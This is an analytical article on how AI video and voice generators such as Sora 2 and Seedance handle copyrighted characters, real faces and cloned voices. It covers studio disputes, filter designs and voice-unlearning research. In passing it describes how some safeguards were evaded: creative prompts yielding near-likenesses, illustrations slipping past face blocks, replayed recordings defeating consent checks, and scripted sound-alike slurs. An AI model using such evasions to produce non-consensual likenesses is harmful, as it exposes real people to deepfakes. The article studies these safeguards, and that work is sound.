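On 11 December 2025, Disney announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI and a three-year licence for some of its characters, according to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*. Within about ten weeks, Disney had gone from demanding Darth Vader's removal from Sora to licensing characters for it. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) mentions a 45% fall in downloads by January and the collapse of the Disney deal, but neither shows how well the filters worked. The closure also makes it hard to settle why research teams disagreed so widely about how often Sora 2 produced public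 figures from plain prompts.

### Two groups complain about Seedance

ByteDance first offered Seedance 2.0 in China, through its video editor Jianying. The clip that made it famous abroad, by the Irish director Ruairí Robinson, showed Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt on a rooftop, according to TechSpot. Neither actor was playing a recognisable character. The Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun reported videos of the manga hero Goku, the superhero Ultraman and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, according to a headline collected on the OECD's *Seedance 2.0 AI Video Generator Causes Copyright Infringement Concerns and Investigation* (2026). So at launch, any safeguards the model had did not stop it from producing videos of characters, actors and a head of government.

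Hollywood's studios complained mainly about the characters. Disney and Paramount sent legal letters first, followed by Warner Bros. Discovery and Netflix. On 20 February, the Motion Picture Association (MPA) sent its own letter, accusing ByteDance of "pervasive and widespread infringement" of its members' intellectual property. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) notes that this was the MPA's first such letter to a major AI company. Sony asked ByteDance to remove its films from the training data and to build controls into the product, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026).

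Warner Bros. argued that the protections ByteDance was now promising were easy to add and should have been there from the start, The Decoder reported. If so, ByteDance could have protected characters earlier without a technical breakthrough but lacked a reason to. Warner Bros. had an interest in saying this, however, and the gaps in other companies' filters suggest that only basic protection is easy to add.

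The actors' union complained separately about its members' faces. ByteDance answered both groups in one sentence, promising to prevent "the unauthorised use of intellectual property and likeness", according to Screen Daily. The MPA did not consider such general statements enough while users could still make recognisable characters and scenes, and it asked for measures that others could verify.

ByteDance had planned to release Seedance 2.0 outside China in mid-March, as an app and as a service for businesses. EMARKETER's *ByteDance delays Seedance 2.0’s global rollout amid Hollywood IP pushback* reports that the company halted the release after the studios' letters. The release resumed within weeks, with new safeguards.

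### What ByteDance added

The relaunched Seedance 2.0 appeared in CapCut, ByteDance's international video editor, in late March. According to The Next Web, the two main blocks were that Seedance would no longer generate video from an uploaded image or video containing a real face, and that CapCut would stop users from generating copyrighted characters without permission. ByteDance said its safety and intellectual property teams had worked with an outside company that attacked the system to find weaknesses. It also added visible and invisible watermarks, which help people trace a video but don't stop anyone from making it.

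To block faces, the system only has to detect whether an upload contains any real person, while blocking characters requires it to identify which character a request or video shows and whether somebody owns it. The simplest explanation is that ByteDance uses two separate filters, and Od concluded the same after trying the product, but ByteDance hasn't described the software in enough detail for outsiders to be certain.

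ByteDance added its safeguards for characters and real people's faces at the same time, so a refusal to generate Tom Cruise after the relaunch doesn't show which safeguard was responsible. If it had blocked characters in March and faces in June, say, a tester could have checked between those dates whether film stars had become harder to generate.

The face block also leaves a gap for famous people. It applies to uploaded pictures and videos, but a model that learned Cruise's face from its training data may be able to draw him from his name. ByteDance would need a prompt filter or an output classifier to prevent that, and The Next Web describes neither for people in its account of the new safeguards. The article mentions tests in which creative prompts still got past the filters and produced "likeness-adjacent" results, which suggest a real person or a character without exactly reproducing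 either.

ByteDance launched first for paying users in seven countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico, but not in the United States. Atlas Cloud, an AI services vendor, says the American launch was on 7 April.

### Seedance 2.5 and the agreement with the studios

ByteDance launched the next version, Seedance 2.5, on 31 July 2026. According to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), users can include up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips in a single request. A reference check may therefore have to examine 50 files before the model starts, and consider them together, because a costume in one picture and a face in another can be harmless separately.

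In August, the Hollywood trade paper Deadline reported that the new version, Seedance 2.5, was blocking attempts to copy Hollywood's intellectual property. WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes* summarises the report in one sentence, which attributes the finding to "research" without giving the researchers' names, the prompts or the number of attempts. Although the headline mentions Cruise and Pitt, the finding in the summary concerns studio property, so it doesn't show that Seedance 2.5 now protects actors. The summary also doesn't mention any tests with politicians or private people.

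On 17 August, ByteDance and the MPA announced a memorandum of understanding. In *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*, Knapp (2026) describes it as a framework for how image and video models in TikTok, CapCut and ByteDance's creative platform Dreamina may draw on existing films and television programmes. The memorandum covers Seedance and the image generator Seedream. The companies released few details.

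Charles Rivkin, the MPA's chief executive, called copyright "a cornerstone of the film and television industry". Sunil (2026), in *Hollywood strikes copyright deal with ByteDance over AI tools*, likewise describes an agreement to strengthen copyright safeguards, and TechNode (2026), in *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute*, attributes ByteDance's new measures to a copyright dispute. The full memorandum might still contain a clause about actors' faces, but the MPA represents studios, which usually own their films and characters but not the actors' faces.

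In Knapp's account, the dispute began with a fake fight between Cruise and Pitt. The most famous clip showed these two real men, but the agreement that followed, as both sides presented it, was about films and television programmes. If the actors benefit, it may be because the block on real faces stays in place, or because a filter for their film characters happens to catch some pictures of them too.

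### A comparison of fifteen generators

The company VN.ai published a broader test in October 2026. *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, an article on the Russian film site Фильм Про, describes it as the first report in a quarterly series. VN.ai compared how often 15 popular generators reproduced film studios' characters, and Midjourney v8.1 did worst. All 15, including Seedance 2.5 and Google's Nano Banana, produced a protected character at least once when the user hadn't named one.

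VN.ai also scored brand safety, its term for whether a generator keeps well-known characters out of unsuitable scenes, such as those with violence or drugs. Midjourney produced such scenes for 37% of text prompts. H3, a video model from the Chinese company MiniMax, did so in 55% of cases when users supplied a starting picture. These figures don't show that H3 is worse than Midjourney, because an uploaded picture already shows the model what the character looks like. That makes the task easier for a generator and harder for its safeguards.

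Фильм Про reports that Seedance's results had improved markedly since the studios sent their letters, but gives no figures. That agrees with Deadline's August report, though the two may not be independent. WorldPing's summary of Deadline's report doesn't name the researchers, so both results could come from the same company. These reports don't establish that the letters caused the improvement, because Seedance 2.5 is a newer model with different training, and ByteDance could have improved its filters for its own reasons.

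VN.ai has a commercial interest in such comparisons. Its parent, ARCOS Labs (2026), sells tests to studios and talent agencies that want to know how closely generators copy what they own, so alarming results are good for business. A finding that Seedance improved is a little more believable because it makes the danger look smaller. But the company also gains if clients believe that measuring and complaining get results.

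Фильм Про's account of the comparison doesn't mention real people. Technical difficulty probably had little to do with the omission, since ARCOS Labs says its software can also measure how accurately generators reproduce human likenesses and that it has delivered reports on this to talent agencies. Testing both characters and real people on the same 15 generators would have shown whether Seedance's protection of people improved along with its protection of characters, and VN.ai appears to have had most of what it needed for such a test.

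### Why the protection arrived in the order it did

Technical transfer explains very little of what happened with either Sora 2 or Seedance. Sora 2's rule for people left most characters available. Its block on Disney's characters left other companies' characters available, and its rule for living celebrities left dead ones available. In the last two examples, the protected and unprotected groups were more alike than fictional characters and real people are. Some transfer could have gone unnoticed in Seedance, but ByteDance announced a specific measure for each group, and those measures are enough to explain what users saw.

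Separate filters, each added by a deliberate decision, fit the evidence much better. Complaints explain much of why a company protects one group and not another. OpenAI honoured Disney's opt-out before the launch and changed the rule for all characters within days of the studios' protests. It promised better enforcement for performers after Cranston and the union objected. ByteDance delayed its international release after the studios wrote to it.

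Legal threats alone might not have moved ByteDance. The legal scholar Andres Guadamuz, cited by The Decoder, argues that the company could ignore an American lawsuit, because a judgment has little effect unless a court can enforce it where ByteDance has assets, and Chinese courts have been unwilling to enforce American copyright claims. But ByteDance wanted to sell Seedance abroad through CapCut, which had more than 400 million monthly users, and studios could make that launch expensive and unpleasant even if they never collected damages. ByteDance's decision to leave the United States out of the initial launch fits this explanation, though the company could also have had political reasons.

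Pressure doesn't explain every safeguard. OpenAI wrote its consent rule for real people before anyone had complained about Sora 2, though after years of disputes over deepfakes, it may have expected complaints. People also couldn't have trusted the cameo feature without the rule. ByteDance's block on real faces protects many people who never wrote to the company. It covers photographs of the Japanese prime minister, who has no studio to represent her, as well as photographs of Brad Pitt.

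That last effect is the closest example in either history of protection spreading from one group to others. Film stars and their union complained, and ByteDance responded with a rule that also covers nurses, schoolchildren and town councillors. The wider coverage came from a choice to detect faces in general, not from the character filter. Detecting all faces was probably simpler than compiling a register of everyone who might object.

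### Blocking every real face

Private people gain more from a block on real faces than from any list, because the block works without identifying the person in the picture. A company can list Tom Cruise because it knows that he exists, has photographs of him and expects people to misuse them. It can't do the same for the councillor without collecting photographs of practically everybody, which would create a privacy problem.

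The rule also works best for people who are not well known, because a model can seldom draw them from a name alone. Blocking uploads therefore removes the main way to make a convincing fake of the councillor, but only one of the ways to make one of Cruise.

A complete block on photographs containing faces also stops users who mean no harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people upload such a photograph, and 30 of them want to embarrass or deceive somebody. The block stops those 30, but it also turns away 970 people who wanted to animate a grandmother's portrait, put themselves in a birthday video or show a client how an advertisement with a hired actor would look. The company has chosen an over-refusal rate of 100% for harmless requests with faces. Film-makers with signed contracts are blocked too, because the filter can't read the contracts.

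Before it closed Sora, OpenAI moved away from such a rule and began to accept photographs of family and friends from users who stated that the people in them had consented. In the invented example, this would let through the 970 and any of the 30 who were willing to lie about consent, though a few might hesitate. The earlier filter worked for the councillor without having to identify who was in the picture. After the change, the councillor's protection depended on a stranger telling the truth about consent.

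A cameo is a better compromise for people who want to take part, because they decide who may use their face and can withdraw permission later. One limit became clear when Altman let others use his likeness and users showed him stealing graphics chips from a shop. He may have found this funny, but a councillor shown doing the same would not. The controls don't help people who have never heard of the app. They depend on the system refusing their faces by default, which requires it to detect that a photograph shows a real person who hasn't agreed.

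ByteDance's stricter rule also fails to block some images, including the illustrations and profile views that Od got past it. The rule applies only where ByteDance runs the check, so a user whose photograph CapCut rejects can try another company's generator.

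## Does protecting a face also protect a voice?

An image check examines only pixels, so it can't detect sound. Blocking the councillor's photograph doesn't stop a user from faking a phone call with a recording of the councillor speaking at a planning meeting, because the call needs no picture. But many video generators now produce picture and sound together, and in one case a photograph alone was apparently enough to produce a real person's voice.

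### How a generator gets a voice

A text-to-speech system turns written words into audio. If the user supplies only the words, or adds a description such as "an elderly man with a hoarse voice", the system generates a made-up voice. To copy a real person's voice, the user adds a short recording of it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do Not Mimic My Voice* how VoiceBox, a speech model from Meta, does this. During training, VoiceBox fills gaps in recordings using the written text and the sound around each gap, so it learns to continue in the same voice. After training, it treats the user's recording as the surrounding sound and the new sentence as the gap to fill. Three seconds of speech can be enough, even from someone who was not in the training data.

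Video generators can also learn voices. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) describes a ByteDance model that generates video and sound together, from text or an image. Such a model has to learn which sounds accompany which pictures, such as which words go with which lip movements. It may also learn to match a particular face with a particular voice if that person appears often enough in its training videos. According to *Seedance 2.0* (2026), users of ByteDance's open platform could give the model's successor up to three audio clips with a request, and the company listed reproducing a reference person's voice as one of the new model's strengths.

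Software recognises a speaker by converting each recording into an embedding and comparing embeddings, much as it does with faces. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) gives typical distances for 24 speakers, using ECAPA-TDNN, a common network. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity, so a lower number means the voices are more alike.

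| Recordings compared | Average distance |
|---|---|
| The same person, twice | 0.28 |
| A person and a synthetic copy from the study's baseline system | 0.52 |
| A person and the most similar other speaker | 0.59 |
| A person and an average speaker | 0.81 |

A filter that blocked everything within 0.40 of a protected voice would block most real recordings of that person but miss the typical copy. Raising the limit to 0.55 would catch the typical copy, but it would also come close to blocking the most similar stranger, and this comparison included only 24 speakers. Newer generators probably make closer copies, which such a filter would catch more easily.

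### A photograph that came with a voice

In February 2026, Pan Tianhong, the founder of the Chinese technology outlet MediaStorm, uploaded a photograph of his face to Seedance 2.0. He supplied no recording, but the resulting video had a voice nearly identical to his, TechNode reported. The model also recreated his office and a view of him from behind, according to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*.

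ByteDance reacted within three days of opening the model to public testing. It said its Chinese video app, Jimeng, would no longer accept realistic photographs or videos of people as reference subjects. Jimeng and another ByteDance app, Doubao, also began requiring users to record their own face and voice live before creating a digital avatar of themselves. ByteDance apparently made these changes before Hollywood's studios sent their first letters, so the similar block in CapCut in March may have been prompted as much by Pan's video as by the complaints from film stars.

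Pan is a popular video creator, so the most likely explanation is that Seedance's training data included his videos and the photograph prompted the model to reproduce what it had learned about him. The office and the rear view support this, because a photograph of a face shows neither. TechNode says the model used no voice samples or authorised data, but an outside tester who knows what he uploaded still can't know what ByteDance trained on.

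The model could also have based the voice on the face, which gives some clues to a person's age and sex. An average voice for a man of Pan's age might sound fairly close to his. This seems less likely to produce a near-identical voice, and it doesn't explain the office. But neither report includes a similarity score or the full prompt, and Pan may have been more inclined to hear himself in a voice coming from his own face. To separate the two explanations, a tester could upload photographs of people who have never published a recording, then measure whether the generated voices match the people pictured better than they match strangers of the same age and sex.

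The councillor's risk depends on which explanation is right. If Seedance had memorised Pan, a photograph poses less risk to people with few videos online, but if it can infer voices from faces, everybody is exposed. A check on uploaded recordings would have missed the problem in both cases, because Pan didn't upload one. ByteDance could prevent this by refusing the photograph, comparing the generated voice with known voices, or removing what the model had learned about him.

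In this case, protecting the face also protected the voice, because ByteDance refused the photograph. But a user could still upload a recording of Pan with a picture of an invented man, and the announcement that TechNode quotes doesn't mention audio references. In its technical report on the model, ByteDance says it assesses and mitigates risks but doesn't describe a check on voices.

### What Sora 2 checked in the sound

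Sora 2's general check on speech used only a transcript, so it could not recognize a voice by its sound. It might flag a generated clip of Tom Cruise confessing to a robbery, if the words broke a rule, but not one that imitated his voice reading the weather forecast.

OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) describes two further audio safeguards. OpenAI blocked attempts to generate music imitating living artists or existing works, and it promised that users' "audio and image likeness" would appear only with their consent. OpenAI says its systems detect and stop "such prompts", so the music rule seems to apply more to the request than to the finished song. A prompt that describes a singer's style without naming them might therefore get through, as descriptions of characters often do. The rule also doesn't cover dead singers, unless the result imitates an existing song. OpenAI published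 no test results for the music rule.

The consent rule was easiest to apply to people who had joined the app. Michigan Public (2025) reported that new users recorded themselves from several angles and recorded their speech, so OpenAI had samples of their faces and voices. It had no samples from people who had never used the app. OpenAI could have built a register of famous voices from public recordings, but it doesn't mention one. The later agreement over Bryan Cranston also covered voices, but it included no explanation of how a filter would recognise them.

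A transcript can also get the words wrong. Transcription software has to choose a spelling for each sound, and it may write a harmless word where a listener hears a slur. Copyleaks, which sells tools for detecting AI content, reports in *83% Fear AI Video Manipulation Following Sora's Launch* that it found racist deepfakes of celebrities made with Sora. In some, celebrities reportedly seemed to utter slurs because users had scripted words that sounded like slurs. One target, the investor Mark Cuban, said he tried to find and delete such videos. Sora let people delete videos that used their cameos, so Cuban had presumably agreed to the use of his face and voice, though not to those words.

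A filter could compare a script with forbidden words by sound instead of spelling. That would catch more of these clips, but it would also flag ordinary sentences that contain similar sounds. Context also matters, since a listener is more likely to hear a slur if the speaker looks angry.

### Checking that the speaker agreed

Voice-cloning services usually ask for consent instead of trying to recognise protected people. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found in March 2025 that four of six services failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required users to tick a box saying the speaker had agreed, NBC Miami reported. Resemble AI asked for a live recording, but testers got around this by playing an old one. Descript required the speaker to record a specific consent statement, which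 is hard to fake without first cloning the voice elsewhere.

Some services still rely on the user's word. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish speech generator that makes "instant" clones after the user states that the speaker has consented. For its higher-quality "professional" clones, the speaker must also read a text live, and software compares that reading with the uploaded recordings. The developers acknowledge that only the user's statement protects people from instant clones. They have no additional rule for public figures.

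The live reading has an advantage over a list of forbidden voices because the service doesn't have to identify the speaker. It only has to check that the recordings and the live reading come from the same person, so it can protect the councillor as well as Tom Cruise. But this check depends on voice matching, which is less accurate when people change how they speak. *InterBias-SV* (2026) measured the equal error rate of 12 systems, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. The average was about 15% when both recordings used a normal voice and 21% when one was whispered. The systems varied widely, so a good one may do far better than these averages.

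People can also try to make their recordings harder to copy. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) adds small calculated changes to a recording before its owner publishes it. In tests with commercial cloning services from ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax, the average similarity between the clone and the real speaker fell from 0.689 to 0.203. This can't help with unprotected recordings that are already online, and politicians and actors have many of those.

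### Recognising a forbidden voice

A company could instead keep a list of forbidden voices and compare every uploaded recording with it. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter with StyleTTS2, an open speech model, in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*. If an upload's similarity to any recording of a forbidden speaker scored above 0.86, the filter replaced the upload with a recording of somebody else. The researchers also tested an ideal version that always identified the speaker correctly, and several methods that change the model's weights. The table shows how closely the generated voice matched the uploaded recording, first for allowed speakers and then for forbidden ones.

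| Safeguard | 1 forbidden speaker | 15 forbidden speakers | 100 forbidden speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| Voice-matching filter | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.63 / 0.64 |
| Filter with perfect knowledge | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.64 |
| Strongest change to the weights | 0.87 / 0.48 | 0.85 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.72 |

The ordinary filter did protect the forbidden speakers, but it apparently replaced almost everybody else's voice too, even with only one speaker on the list. A score of 0.63 is about what the ideal filter gets when it substitutes a different person's voice. The filter compared each upload with every recording of the forbidden speaker and needed only one match, so it had many chances to make a mistake. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms. The ideal filter worked equally well for one speaker and for 100, which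 suggests that the difficulty is in recognising the voice rather than blocking it.

A larger test shows how hard it is to choose a threshold. For *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, Kato (2026) collected recordings of 1,168 Japanese voice actors, enrolled about 1,100 of them in a register, and made clones of 120. The table shows results for one cloning system, Seed-VC, with an ordinary English-trained recognition network and one trained on Japanese voice actors. The thresholds run from strict to loose.

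| False-match rate on real voices | Ordinary network: clone matched the right actor | Ordinary network: wrong actor came first | Voice-actor network: clone matched the right actor | Voice-actor network: wrong actor came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1% | 14.2% | 0.3% | 57.1% | 0.0% |
| About 5% | 26.8% | 2.1% | 69.7% | 0.3% |
| About 10% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 76.1% | 0.4% |
| Equal error rate | 68.2% | 19.0% | 81.8% | 1.5% |

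With the ordinary network, a filter strict enough to avoid naming the wrong actor misses about six clones in seven. The specialised network does much better, but still misses 18% at the loosest setting. Kato found that the embeddings of synthetic speech differ systematically from those of real speech, so a threshold chosen on real recordings doesn't work well for clones.

False matches also affect people who aren't on the register. When Kato cloned the voices of 65 freelance actors who weren't enrolled, about half the clones matched an enrolled actor on the ordinary network. The freelancers' real recordings matched at nearly the same rate. A filter like this could stop someone from cloning their own voice because it resembles a celebrity's. Kato recommends letting the system pass doubtful cases to a person, which is feasible in a legal dispute but slow for a service that handles thousands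 of requests an hour.

### Removing a speaker from the model

Leaving a person out of the training data makes it harder for an image generator to draw them from a name, but it does little to stop a voice generator from cloning their voice once a user supplies a recording. When Kim and colleagues retrained VoiceBox from scratch without the recordings of ten speakers, the similarity between those speakers' real and cloned voices fell only from 0.708 to 0.687, because the model could still copy voices that weren't in its training data.

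Their own method teaches the model to ignore a forgotten speaker's recording. The original model, θ, first reads the text *y* with no recording to follow, which gives a different voice each time. The researchers then train the altered model, θ⁻, to produce that random voice when it receives the same text with a recording *x* of the forgotten speaker:

$$\theta^-(x,y)\approx\theta(y)$$

The method aims for a random voice because a user could reverse a fixed change, such as a higher pitch. Similarity for the ten forgotten speakers fell to 0.169, about the level of two unrelated people, while for other speakers it fell only from 0.649 to 0.631. Human listeners' similarity ratings for the forgotten speakers also fell, from 4.44 to 1.28 on a five-point scale. The method worked about as well for a speaker from outside the training data.

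Lertpetchpun and colleagues got less encouraging results with more speakers. Their strongest method clearly separated one forbidden speaker from the allowed ones, but it made speech less intelligible when someone tried to clone the forbidden speaker. With 100 forbidden speakers, the gap in similarity shrank to 0.06, and results for the allowed voices got worse too. A commercial service might have to protect thousands of people. The researchers also warn that the generated speech closely resembled at least one other person on the forbidden list. That warning may be too pessimistic, because the similarity score was just as high when the ideal filter substituted an allowed speaker. The high score probably reflects how closely the embeddings are packed together more than a failure to make the model forget those voices.

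Changing the weights for every new request is slow, so Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, alter the model's internal signals while it is speaking. They compare the signals for a protected speaker with the average for 30 other people. The difference gives a direction *S*, scaled to length 1, that represents what is distinctive about the speaker. At selected layers and steps, the method subtracts that part of the signal *X*:

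$$\bar X=X-\alpha\,(X\cdot S)\,S$$

With α at 1, this would remove exactly the part of *X* that points along *S*, but the researchers used 1.2, which subtracts slightly more. The method needs only one recording of the speaker and no training, so a company could add the councillor to the list on the day of a complaint. However, for speakers from outside the training data, similarity fell only from 0.668 to 0.488, which leaves much of the voice intact.

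The experiment also assumed that the system knew when a recording came from a protected speaker, so it didn't measure false alarms. In practice, this method would need the same recognition step that caused so much trouble for the voice-matching filter. When the researchers repeated Kim and colleagues' method on F5-TTS, the open speech model they used for their tests, similarity fell only to 0.510, so the method's success on VoiceBox may not carry over to other generators.

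None of these experiments altered a video model. Removing Pan's voice from a speech generator would have no effect on Seedance. Erasing his face from Seedance might break the link to his voice, depending on how the model stores the two.

### When a character speaks

Darth Vader's mask and armour belong to Disney, but his voice in the original *Star Wars* films is largely that of the actor James Earl Jones. A character's voice is therefore the clearest example of overlap between protecting characters and protecting real people. A filter that recognises the mask will block a clip of Vader speaking, and so protect Jones's voice without having any information about it. Here a safeguard for a character does protect a real person, but only while the mask is visible. The filter would not block the same voice coming from an unmasked stranger or an audio file with no picture.

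The overlap also means that when a character filter fails, an actor's protection can fail too. In 404 Media's test with *American Dad*, Sora 2 reproduced the characters' voices as well as their looks. The request didn't need to mention the voice actors, and their faces never appeared. A rule against depicting public figures could have caught this only if it included a check on the sound.

Voice matching could in principle fill this gap, but actors deliberately change their voices to perform characters. Kato cites an experiment in which ten female voice actors each read the same text in five character styles. The ordinary network's equal error rate was 2.6% when both recordings used the same style and 25.1% when the styles differed. A register containing only an actor's natural voice would miss many of the characters. Kato tried storing up to eight recordings per actor, but this made practically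 no difference to how many clones the specialised network caught.

Human listeners aren't a reliable standard for acted voices either. In another experiment that Kato describes, regular viewers of an online performer judged whether pairs of clips came from the same speaker. When one clip was of the performer and the other of somebody else, 56% said they were the same person. The test used only one performer, so the figure is rough.

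The actor's legal position is also weaker than the studio's, since copyright protects the character but not the voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects voices and covers tools whose main purpose is to clone them, but in Japan, according to Kato, no court has yet decided whether publicity rights extend to a voice. If a studio licenses a character to an AI company, the character filter has to let that character through. The contracts determine whether the license includes the actor's voice, but a generator that learned the character and voice together may not be able to separate them.

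A user can also generate a voice close to an actor's by accident. Kato generated 60 fictitious voices from written descriptions alone. The specialised network matched 12% of them to a real actor, and the ordinary one matched 17%. The two networks didn't agree on any of the matches, which suggests that the resemblances were more likely coincidental than the result of memorising actors' voices. A studio that asks for a new cartoon villain could therefore receive a voice that one filter blocks as a copy of a real actor and another accepts as original.

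## Do limits on likeness stop fabricated crimes?

A limit on likeness stops a fabricated crime only by keeping the person out of the video. If the person can appear, either because they agreed to it or because the filter doesn't recognise them, a likeness filter doesn't restrict what they are shown doing. It also can't stop fabricated crimes by invented people, which can discredit a whole group of real people.

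### Who appears, what they do and how real it looks

A character filter only has to detect who appears. If a company forbids Darth Vader, the filter can block him whatever he is doing. A false accusation requires a real person whom viewers can identify, an act that would disgrace them, and enough realism for viewers to believe it happened. A company may have good reasons to allow each of these separately, since crime films need thieves and advertisers need realistic footage.

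A company could check the person and the act separately and block a request if either check fails. The table applies this approach to Sora 2. At launch, its rules allowed the likeness of Sam Altman, who had opted in, but forbade graphic violence and Tom Cruise's likeness.

| | Act allowed by itself | Act forbidden by itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Person allowed** | Passes: Altman walks through a shop. Also passes: Altman steals from the shop | Blocked: Altman in a scene of graphic violence |
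| **Person not allowed** | Blocked: Cruise walks through a shop | Blocked: Cruise in a scene of graphic violence |

Altman's fabricated theft is classified the same way as his harmless shopping trip. If the company checked the person and the act separately, it could block the theft only by banning Altman or banning shoplifting. A rule that covers the person and the act together, such as one against showing real people committing crimes, would work better, and a language model that reads the whole request could apply it. The illegal activities category in the video benchmarks doesn't test such a rule, because it includes any crime, whoever commits it.

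Even a combined rule works only when the crime is visible. A video of the councillor accepting an envelope from a builder looks like a bribe only if viewers think the envelope contains cash rather than, say, a birthday card. The accusation may come entirely from a caption that somebody adds after the video is generated.

### Sam Altman steals some graphics chips

On the day Sora 2 launched, Gabriel Petersson, a Sora developer at OpenAI, posted a fake security-camera clip of Altman stealing graphics chips from a Target store. Petersson said it was the most liked video in the app, according to PetaPixel's *People Are Making AI Videos of Sam Altman Stealing Content* (2025). Other users made videos of Altman stealing chips from Pikachu or artwork from the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki.

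People who registered their likeness with Sora could keep it to themselves or share it with selected friends, mutual friends or everyone (Gizmodo, 2025). Altman had shared his with everyone, so the clip broke no consent rule, even though the theft it showed was invented. At first, people who shared their likeness had almost no control over what others did with it, according to 9to5Mac's *When people create Sora deepfakes of you, you can now set limits*.

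The clip probably did Altman no harm. He runs the company, the joke advertised its new app, and few viewers can have believed he would shoplift computer parts. Futurism saw the clip as showing how easily someone could make such footage of anyone. The security-camera style would be a particular problem for the councillor, because people are used to seeing real thefts filmed that way and expect poor picture quality.

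The boxer and internet personality Jake Paul also let others use his likeness, and users made videos of him shoplifting from Taco Bell and holding up a 7-Eleven. Paul announced that he was an OpenAI investor and that videos of him had received more than a billion views in six days, according to Scientific American's *Jake Paul’s Sora Stunt Previews Risks and Rewards of a Deepfake Marketplace*. Paul and Altman both stood to gain from the attention, so their cases are weak evidence of how people without a stake in the company would feel.

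### Does consent to appear cover any act?

People who let strangers use their faces may expect some of the results, as Altman must have expected jokes at his expense, but they can't meaningfully agree to uses they haven't imagined. The journalist Katie Notopoulos opened her likeness to everyone and found that a stranger had made a video of her pregnant. The stranger's other videos were all of pregnant women, and she recognised them as fetish content. Willison (2025), in *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, doubts that any classifier could protect people from this, given how many fetishes there are. Checking the act alone wouldn't help, because a pregnant woman is an innocent subject, just as a shoplifter is an ordinary character in a film.

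Sharing with friends carries a smaller version of the same risk. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, told NPR in a report carried by Michigan Public that Sora 2 could make very realistic videos of friends saying things they would never say. A friend who makes such a clip as a joke may not be able to control where it spreads.

OpenAI soon allowed people to restrict how others used their likeness. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, said they could write instructions such as a ban on political commentary or on a particular word. This let people agree to appear without agreeing to every act, but they had to foresee what they wanted to forbid. By March 2026, OpenAI also offered an optional stricter setting that limited embarrassing situations, which might have covered shoplifting.

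A safer default would forbid showing someone committing a crime unless that person had specifically agreed to it. Altman and Paul could still have agreed, and people who never opened the settings would have been better protected. Sora instead relied heavily on people noticing a problem afterwards. They could delete videos of themselves, including other users' drafts, but Gizmodo points out that deleting a video doesn't remove copies users have already downloaded.

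If the councillor had never joined Sora, somebody could have uploaded a photograph of them instead. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it applied even stricter safeguards to videos made from photographs of people than to registered likenesses, but it didn't say which acts these safeguards ruled out. It gave sexual material, terrorist propaganda and the promotion of self-harm as examples of content it tried to block before generation, so it is unclear whether the system would have blocked a video of a bribe.

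### Satire

The clip of Altman stealing Miyazaki's artwork makes a point about AI companies, which many artists accuse of using their work without permission. A rule against showing real people committing crimes would block both that clip and a cartoon of a finance minister picking a taxpayer's pocket.

Broad rules about politicians can easily have this effect. *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, the benchmark described earlier, classes caricatures, parodies and other mocking pictures of political leaders as risky. A classifier trained on those labels would learn to treat satire as a reason to block a picture.

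Politicians don't apply a consistent standard either. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a bill requiring platforms to remove deceptive digitally altered content during elections. A year later he was posting AI videos of an oafish JD Vance, the US vice-president. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) argues that the videos seem to contradict the spirit of that bill. That criticism is a little harsh, because CJR calls the Vance figure cartoonish, and few people would mistake it for the real man.

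A company could draw the line at realism, allowing a drawing of a politician taking a bribe but refusing fake security footage of the same scene. That would block some good satire of powerful people, as well as Petersson's clip, which was obviously a joke to people who knew who Altman was. For private people the loss seems small, because hardly anyone needs lifelike footage of a town councillor stealing to make a political point.

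Checking whether the user calls the video satire is less useful, because the filter cannot verify the claim. Even a video sincerely meant as satire can look like evidence after somebody crops out the label and reposts it.

### Public figures at a protest and with Jeffrey Epstein

In October 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University prompted six image and video generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. The Columbia Journalism Review reported results for five of them.

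| Generator | Public figures allowed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | All fifteen | Included Zohran Mamdani, though the likeness was inaccurate |
| Meta AI | All but one | Refused Taylor Swift; also failed to draw Mamdani accurately |
| ChatGPT | About half | Allowed JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the New York mayoral candidates |
| Gemini | At least five | Allowed Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and Andrew Cuomo |
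| Sora | Only people whose cameo the user tagged | Allowed Sam Altman |

OpenAI let public figures opt out of ChatGPT's image generator but required them to opt in to Sora, explaining that realistic video and audio raise greater concerns about likeness and deception. Sora's rule could still fail. Within a day of the app's release, the detection company Reality Defender used more sophisticated methods to make deepfakes of people with it.

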